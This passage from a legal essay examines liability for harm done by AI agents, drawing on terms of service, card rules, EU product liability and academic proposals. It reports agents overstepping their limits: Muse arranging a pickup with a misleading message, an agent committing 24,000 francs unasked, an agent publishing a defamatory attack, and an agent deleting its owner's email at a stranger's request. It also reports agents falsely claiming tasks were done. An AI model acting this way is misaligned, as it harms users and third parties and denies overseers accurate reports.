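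Meta's agent, Muse, checks with the user more often. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and keeps a full record of what it has done. A second program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes Sentinel as a gate on outgoing traffic rather than a content filter, so it is not designed to catch a polite email that makes a false promise.

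A case from Muse's first weeks shows how a user can consent to more than they realise. Matt Robb of Toronto was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb was away, although Muse's message suggested that he was at home, and that the buyer left empty-handed after about 20 minutes.

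Robb attributes this to a standing setting that let Muse reply to Marketplace messages, but he had expected it to ask again before arranging a visit. In late September Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. If the setting covered the messages, Robb had in a sense authorised them all in advance, but he had not adopted them as his own. The buyer had no way to know this and reasonably thought that Robb had invited them over.

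Payments for Muse go through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, and Link's terms are the most explicit of all. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), effective 20 October 2026, make users responsible for their agent's transactions as if they had made them themselves, even if a transaction differs from their instructions or results from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The only exception is a technical failure on Stripe's side.

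Stripe also has users agree that their agent is an "electronic agent" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and that its purchases bind them. The Act left it unclear what happens when software ignores an instruction. Under Stripe's clause the user is bound in that case too, at least between the user and Stripe.

Owen would have been better off with Link than with the agent that had his saved card. According to Stripe, the user approves the total in the chat when Muse buys something. Owen would have seen $740 and could have refused. If the shop doesn't accept Link, Muse receives a single-use card number that works only for that purchase.

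But a customer who approves the total can still miss other mistakes. If the agent had found a $480 flight on the wrong Friday, the price would have looked fine, and Owen would probably have approved it. He could then ask Stripe for a refund. Stripe decides these requests case by case, can send the customer back to the seller, and normally doesn't refund people who have changed their minds. Its terms don't make clear whether an agent's misreading of the date would count as a mistake or a change of mind.

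### Shops and card networks

Some sellers' terms allow agents but leave the risk with the customer. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, warns customers that an outside automated system they connect may make errors or act against their intentions, and ConductAtlas quotes its statement that Instacart is not responsible. Unity, which makes software for video games, treats an AI agent using a customer's account as the customer, so any breach of Unity's rules by the agent counts as the customer's.

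Other sellers try to keep agents out. Since 20 February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred "buy-for-me agents" and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay permits it. Amazon's conditions also restrict agents, and the Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to regulate access through such terms. A ban gives eBay a reason to cancel Owen's order or close his account, but the sale is still his. A shop that takes his money after its systems have accepted the order would struggle to argue otherwise.

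When a purchase goes wrong, many people first turn to their card company. Visa and Mastercard let a cardholder's bank reverse a payment on certain grounds, which is called a chargeback. Common grounds are that the goods never came or weren't as described. Neither ground helps Owen, because the airline is ready to fly him to Denver as advertised. He would have to argue that he never authorised the payment.

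That argument is weak because Owen handed over his card, as Martin did in the American Express case. The federal rules for debit cards are similar. If a consumer gives someone a card, that person's payments count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Both rules assume that the borrower is a person, so a bank could rely on them against Owen only by analogy.

Both card networks announced schemes in April 2025 that let a cardholder record a limit in advance. The agent pays with a token, a number that stands in for the card, and the cardholder can attach conditions to it. If Owen's $500 limit had been in the token, the payment system could have refused the $740 charge. Even if the charge had gone through, Owen would have had a record of the limit from before the purchase. Without one, his bank has only his word and a chat log from the agent that made the mistake.

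### Strangers and consumer law

A contract binds the people who agree to it. Many of the clauses on ownership and responsibility begin "as between you and" the company, which limits them to those two parties. Mr Hobbs never accepted any terms for the email assistant. If he sues the software firm over the assistant's offer to share the plumber's bill, the firm can't defeat his claim by showing that Helen agreed to take responsibility. Walters was in the same position with OpenAI's terms.

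Strangers generally can't rely on these clauses either, because an outsider can normally enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give the outsider that right. If the attack on Shambaugh had appeared on Moltbook after March, the site's terms would have made the operator "solely responsible", but the operator would have made that promise to Moltbook. Shambaugh would still have needed a claim of his own, such as defamation.

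The terms matter more once a third party has won damages from a developer, because an indemnity lets the developer try to recover the money from the user. The indemnity is worth only as much as the user can pay, so one from someone on a $20 subscription would make no noticeable difference to a claim as large as Wolf River Electric's.

A duty to check is limited in the same way. OpenAI can tell its users to verify what they read, and a user who ignores this will find it harder to complain to OpenAI. But the person whose reputation suffers made no such promise. The Munich judges gave no weight to Google's argument that users can check an AI Overview.

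The law overrides some terms even between the parties to the contract. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and a clause that excludes this duty doesn't bind the consumer. Meta has apparently adjusted its contract to this law. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability*, found that Muse's terms make Meta answer for more of the agent's mistakes in the UK than in the US. If Meta can take on more responsibility for the same software in the UK, its US terms reflect what the law allows more than anything about the technology. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* have changed less on this point, since they still make users responsible for their Content.

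American law gives consumers less protection. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's US terms, a contract still can't excuse a company from its own fraud or its violations of law. Courts there can also refuse to enforce terms that are grossly one-sided.

Stripe has US users agree that purchases by an agent they connected don't count as "Unauthorized Transactions" under its protection scheme. Stripe can define its own scheme, but no agreement can waive the rights that the federal statute on electronic payments gives consumers. If a judge decided that a purchase by a malfunctioning agent was unauthorised under the statute, a debit card customer would keep the statutory protection regardless of Stripe's terms. No one knows yet how a judge would decide, and the rule about lending a card gives Stripe a respectable argument that the purchase was authorised.

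Few such questions will reach a judge. OpenAI and Stripe both require most American consumers to take disputes to private arbitration and bar them from joining class actions. OpenAI lets new users opt out within 30 days and allows individual claims in small claims courts. Those courts suit a loss of Moffatt's size, but other judges seldom follow their rulings. So companies may rely on these clauses for years without finding out which are valid.

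### Whose instructions the model follows

AI companies also publish rules for the models themselves. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude ranks the parties it calls Claude's "principals". Claude should normally trust Anthropic most, then "operators", who are usually deployers, and then users, though Anthropic says the ranking isn't strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users, but it can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should treat instructions in a document or email from somebody else only as information.

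OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar ranking. Versions published since September 2025 put OpenAI's fundamental rules first, followed by its system-level rules, instructions from "developers", instructions from users, and default behaviour, which any of the others can override. "Developers" here means businesses that build on the model, not OpenAI itself.

These rankings determine what a model should do when instructions conflict, but not who is liable if it does the wrong thing. Anthropic comes closest to addressing liability when it notes that operators, by accepting its usage policies, take on responsibility for seeing that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms. It also asks Claude to weigh legal and financial harm to Anthropic, but neither passage would help an injured person decide whom to sue.

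The contracts assign responsibility in almost the reverse order of authority over the agent. The developer's rules outrank everyone's, but the developer accepts the least responsibility. The user's instructions rank below the deployer's, yet the consumer terms make the user responsible for the results. This is less unfair than it looks when the user's request drives the whole task, as when someone asks for an insulting email and gets one. It is harder to defend when the words came from the developer's or deployer's instructions.

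In Helen's case, the software firm had told the model to close each email with a constructive offer, and she had given no instruction about money that conflicted with this. The model did what both of them asked. If the firm's terms resemble Anthropic's or OpenAI's, Helen is responsible for the email and should have checked it, even though the assistant sent it without showing it to her and she could not see the instruction that produced the offer.

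## Proposals for dividing liability

Terms of service determine who pays as between a company and its customers. When a third party sues, a court can divide the damages by fault, as American courts do after a crash involving several careless drivers. In Helen's case, the court would have to divide fault among a developer, a software firm and a user, none of whom chose the words. Two articles from 2026 propose methods for this, one starting from the exchange between the user and the agent, and the other mainly from how the developer designed the agent.

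### Who set the goal and who chose the means

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act jointly by fitting their plans together. Yao doesn't think software shares anyone's plans, but users often treat an agent as though it does. Yao therefore proposes that courts look for the point where the agent's steps departed from what the user had authorised.

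| Situation | Example | Who answers, on Yao's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The user controls every step | A calculator or text editor | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | "Book me a flight" | The developer or deployer, if the agent could take a risky step without asking; the user shares the blame if they knowingly gave it a free hand |
| The AI recommends something and the user does it | Citations for a court brief | The user, if the tool was open about its sources and doubts; the developer may share the blame if it wasn't |
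| The agent replaces the user's goal with another | A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm | The developer, without proof of carelessness |

Each rule is based on one for human workers. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber, asks for a result and leaves the methods to the contractor, so they generally aren't liable for careless work. Yao applies this rule when the AI agent chooses the means. An agent that replaces the user's goal is more like a delivery driver who abandons his round for an outing of his own. The employer isn't liable for an accident on such an outing, which lawyers call a frolic.

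To sort a case, a judge would put four questions to the log of prompts, steps and approvals:

1. Did a person give the agent a goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Did the agent have permission for the act?
4. Was the act high-risk, for example because it was irreversible, had legal consequences or affected outsiders, and did the agent do it without asking?

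### A sponsorship agreed overnight

Yao's main example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

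Heyneman had given the agent the goal of getting access to Davos. Buying a sponsorship is an expensive but ordinary way into a conference, so the agent was still pursuing that goal and was not on a frolic. A request for meetings doesn't authorize spending $31,000, though the log might show that he had granted wide payment powers in the settings. The commitment was plainly high-risk, and by his account he never approved it. The case therefore belongs with those in which the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.

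Under Yao's scheme, Heyneman would not automatically be liable for those means. The court would ask why the supplier let the agent negotiate and agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would bear a share of the liability if he had knowingly given the agent blanket power to make contracts.

This applies the contractor rule, which covers wrongs such as flooding the flat below, to the separate question of whether a contract is binding. An estate agent is often an independent contractor but can still bind a client when acting within their actual or apparent authority. Whether the organisers could hold Heyneman to the 24,000 francs depends on what he had led them to believe, and Yao's four questions don't cover that.

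The scheme is better suited to a claim by Heyneman to recover his €4,000 from the company that supplied the agent. Even then, American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in tort, and the supplier's terms probably make him responsible for whatever his agent does. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, warn that such terms can eliminate entire legal claims. Yao would let a waiver increase the user's share of the blame if it was informed and specific, but a clause that hardly anyone reads would not meet those conditions.

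The frolic comparison also leaves a gap, because a driver who goes off on his own is still liable for any accident he causes, but an AI agent can't be. Yao therefore moves liability to the developer, arguing that a system able to abandon the user's goal without checking has a defective design. That may well be right, but it is a product liability argument, and the law on frolics doesn't support it.

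The hardest cases depend on whether the agent changed its goal or only chose bad means. Yao divides the attack on Shambaugh into stages, treating the agent's setup to fix bugs and write a blog as ordinary delegation, writing the attack as a move towards replacing the goal, and publishing it as a high-risk act without approval. But Rathbun's operator had told the agent to reply to comments and blog about its work, and the post was a reply to a rejection of that work. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and the decision might move most of the liability from the operator to whoever built the software.

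Yao argues that a court should classify each step separately, and that detailed logs will make this easier. Logs can show what the agent did, but they help less when the dispute is about what it was trying to achieve, because the agent's own notes are uncertain evidence of that.

The proposal is more useful as a standard for designing agents. Yao wants developers to make agents ask before high-risk acts, show how sure they are and where their information comes from, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter without detection. Programming agents such as Claude Code already ask before running certain commands. Yao would extend this to legal risks, such as spending a large sum or publishing a factual claim about someone, but concedes that users may come to approve these requests without thinking.

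### A graph with weighted arrows

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts draw a diagram in which the people, companies and AI agents involved are points, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label, such as "control prompt", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. The AI agents are included only so that the court can trace the harm back through them, since an AI system can't be liable.

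The weights depend on three features of the system that stand in for human fault. The goal its developer built into it stands in for intent, and its capacity to predict outcomes stands in for foresight. Its safeguards show how much care the developer took. For the last of these, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

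B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the firm behind Helen's email assistant could make it ask before offering a user's money, at a cost in delay and annoyance worth 5 pence per email. If one email in 200 would otherwise contain an unwanted offer, and the average one costs the user £100, the expected loss is 50 pence per email. Leaving out the question would be careless.

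In their main example, a naive user asks an agent called CreatorBot for "a comprehensive report on market trends for the renewable energy sector". CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy copyrighted material on a huge scale. The user's request was innocent, and the software gave no notice of the other agents, so the arrow from the user is light.

The arrow from the developer is heavy because Mukherjee and Chang suppose a lawsuit would show that the developer had rewarded the system for collecting data quickly and put legal compliance second. It would also show that in internal tests the system had favoured infringing copying as the most efficient method, that it had ignored warnings recorded in its logs, and that the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. In another version, the user tells the agent to get round the access restrictions on a competitor's research site, and both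 arrows are heavy.

The judge or jury would assign the weights. Mukherjee and Chang write in a footnote that this would be a central task at trial, informed by documents, experts and legal argument. They suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, while a pattern of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one. They would accept a scale from 1 to 5 instead, but give no rule for converting heavy and light arrows into percentages of the damages.

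The graph records a judgment that somebody has already reached by ordinary means. Two competent experts could draw the same arrows for CreatorBot but weight them differently, and nothing in the method would show which of them was right. The example looks decisive because the evidence against the developer is so strong that a jury would blame it without a diagram.

Mukherjee and Chang reply, fairly, that courts already make structured judgments of this kind, as with Hand's formula. A jury that divides fault has to produce percentages anyway. The graph would at least make the jury ask the same questions about every party, which could stop it from blaming whoever happened to type the request.

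They also acknowledge that the method doesn't always help victims. If the developer had tested thoroughly, built good safeguards and received no warning, its arrow would be light too, and nobody would be liable. They see this as proper protection for careful developers. They narrow the gap by treating a developer as knowing about any risk that the system flagged. A risk score that a system calculates before acting is much better evidence than a chatbot's later account of itself, the kind of evidence Starbuck offered against Google. But the rule could discourage developers from recording risk scores.

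### What each method leaves out

Sorting the parties by speaking role relies on facts that both proposals ignore, and the reverse is also true.

| | Speaking role | *Acting with AI* | *Operational Agency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts it needs | The name, address or page the recipient saw, and who "I" appeared to be | The user's request and permissions, the agent's steps, and any approvals | The developer's goals, tests, warnings and safeguards, and what the user knew |
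| Question it suits | Whose promise or statement was this? | Should the user have seen this step first? | Did someone build or use the system carelessly? |
| What it ignores | How careful anyone was | What the recipient could reasonably believe | What the recipient could reasonably believe |

For Helen's email, the graph's heaviest arrow would probably go to the software firm, whose instructions and missing safeguards led to the offer. That makes sense if she wants her money back from the firm. But Mr Hobbs wants to know whether Helen has agreed to share the bill, and the log and the firm's test reports can't settle that because he didn't see them.

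Yao's scheme comes closer to the speaking roles than the graph does. It separates the goal from the means, much as Levinson's spokesperson takes the motive from somebody else but chooses the words. One weakness is that it assumes a single user. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. One agent wiped out its owner's email setup at somebody else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The answer to Yao's opening question is yes, because a person had given the agent a goal, but that person had no right to give it.

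The graph works better here because it can include the owner, the outsider, the makers of the agent software and the company that trained the model. Shapira and colleagues list mostly the same candidates and leave open which is at fault.

### Product liability for the developer

Both proposals are attempts to divide fault. Product liability makes much of this unnecessary, because a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union revised its product liability rules to account for software in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some sources give 9 December, the date in the original text before the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it.

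The Directive defines software as a product, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to a notice from the legal information service DataGuidance. A company that puts its own name on another company's product is also a manufacturer. The software firm that sells Helen's assistant would therefore count as one, and the developer of the model might be liable alongside it for a defective component. An injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide it between themselves. Their terms of service can't limit the claim.

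The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules on evidence make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and will presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Such rules might have helped Walters, who lost to OpenAI partly for lack of evidence.

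They wouldn't have helped him, though, because the Directive covers only three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

Money lost as a result of such damage counts, but purely financial loss and harm to reputation don't. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand will answer for harm to people but not for lost money. Moffatt's fare, Owen's ticket and Heyneman's €4,000 wouldn't be covered. Wolf River Electric couldn't claim for anything, since only natural persons can. Someone in Shambaugh's position could claim only if the attack had made them ill. If an agent deleted somebody's family photographs, that loss would be covered.

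Even a bodily injury might not be enough for a claim if it came from something the AI wrote. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Under the new Directive's preamble, information is still not a product. It is unsettled whether bad advice from a chatbot is information or a fault in the software. The Directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include OpenClaw.

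The main objection to relying on product liability is therefore that it does not cover most of the harm that words cause. Defenders of product liability can answer that national laws on contract, defamation and negligence still apply. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove for any kind of loss that national law covered, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

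*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules on 22 October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Regulators can fine developers under the Act, but a fine doesn't compensate a person harmed by an agent. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) mentions another concern, harm that systems cause during testing. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover such harm, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

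### Treating the agent like a dangerous animal

Another option is to make whoever releases an agent pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. The law already does this with some animals. Mukherjee and Chang note that an animal can't be sued, so the claim goes to its owner or keeper. In American law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes, but a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was abnormally dangerous.

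Strict liability would depend on which animal the agent is compared to. If Rathbun was like a dog, its operator might escape strict liability for the first attack, but not for a second one after Shambaugh's complaint. If it was like a tiger, the operator would be strictly liable for both. The tiger is the better comparison for false statements, because anyone who runs a language model should expect them. It is a poor comparison for most other purposes, since millions of people use AI agents without harming anyone.

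The rule also favours developers. Liability for a dog falls on its keeper and not usually on its breeder, but a developer has far more influence over a model than a breeder has over a dog. The rule covers only physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to insults and bad bargains.

Critics can object that strict liability makes a careful person pay for something they could not have prevented. Supporters can reply that it doesn't accuse anyone of carelessness. It makes the person who benefits from an activity bear its costs, which gives them a reason to ask whether they need an agent that publishes without review. Yao credits the law professor David Vladeck with arguing in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable rule for autonomous machines. Insurance could spread the cost, and Yao notes that the insurer HSB began offering AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026.

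Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, extends strict liability to criminal law, for cases such as an agent that hires people online who don't know they are helping with a crime. He would hold users strictly liable only for commonly known risks, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. Limiting users' liability in this way makes sense for damages too, but it is less reassuring in criminal law, because a conviction without fault is much harsher than an order to pay damages.

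For contracts, Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman compromise. An enslaved person had no legal personality but could manage a fund for the master. People who did business with them could claim from the master up to the value of the fund, or the whole sum if the master had ordered the deal. If courts treated AI agents this way, Heyneman could have put €1,000 in his agent's wallet and risked no more than that. The organisers would need some way to see the size of the fund, or users could make large promises with little money at risk.

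### Taking back the gains

A claim for unjust enrichment seeks the defendant's gains rather than compensation for the claimant's losses. *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2024) proposes using such claims against social media platforms whose algorithms promote harmful content. Gordon-Tapiero's *Unreal and Unjust* applies the idea to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. The defendant is the company behind the technology, so the victim doesn't have to find whoever made the fake, and the company's profits are easier to measure than the victim's humiliation. Shapira and colleagues, including Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, list unjust enrichment alongside product liability as a possible basis for claims over harm by AI agents.

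A claim for the developer's profits appeals most when the user is anonymous. In principle, Shambaugh could have made one against the company whose model wrote the post, if he had learned which company that was. But the company's gain from the post would have been tiny, because generating 1,100 words costs a customer a few cents at most. A claim for all the profits from a model would be worth much more, but most of those profits come from people who harmed nobody.

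Taking away a developer's gain is also legally difficult. American courts generally do so only if the defendant obtained the gain at the claimant's expense or by a legal wrong. Shambaugh gave the model's developer nothing, so he would have to prove a wrong, which again means defamation or negligence. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that orders making a company give up an algorithm or the data behind it often fail to serve their purpose, because many parties control an AI system.

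The best defense of claims for a company's profits is that they suit repeated conduct by one company. If a developer kept selling a feature it knew was inventing criminal records, a court could take the profits from that feature, which would remove the reason to keep selling it. A hundred victims with small losses might never sue individually.

### Records that a court would need

All of these approaches depend on evidence that Shambaugh, for example, didn't have.

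| Record | What it would show | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier attached to the agent | Who runs it | Any claim against the user, especially under strict liability |
| A mandate signed by the user | What limits the user set beforehand | Purchases and other contracts |
| A log of actions and approvals | Which steps the user saw and accepted | *Acting with AI* |
| Test reports and risk warnings | What the developer could foresee | *Operational Agency* and product liability |
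| Revenue by feature | What the company gained | Unjust enrichment |

An identifier is a code attached to an agent's messages that links them to a registered person or company. Shapira and colleagues trace the idea through several proposals, including one by OpenAI researchers in 2023. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, with identity and authorization among its priorities. An identifier doesn't prove that its owner approved a message, just as a car's number plate identifies the keeper but doesn't prove who was driving.

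A signed mandate, like those in Google's payments protocol, does more, because its cryptographic signature no longer matches if anyone changes the user's limits. A mandate forbidding payments above €500 without his approval would have protected Heyneman, because the organisers could have seen that the agent had no power to promise 24,000 francs, and he could have proved to the supplier that it broke his instructions. Mandates work well for prices and dates, but it is much harder to write one that tells an agent what not to say about people.

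Logs are the most informative records but also the easiest to distort. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied sometimes reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not, and they could mistake an impostor for their owner. A court would therefore need a record of what the software did, made by something other than the model. An approval should carry the user's signature, because anyone could have written a chat message saying that the owner agreed.

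The company most likely to be sued often controls the log. Yao would let courts treat a missing or selective log as evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping it, much as the EU Directive presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence. This works only if the claimant knows whom to sue, so a claim against an anonymous operator like Rathbun's would first require the identifier.
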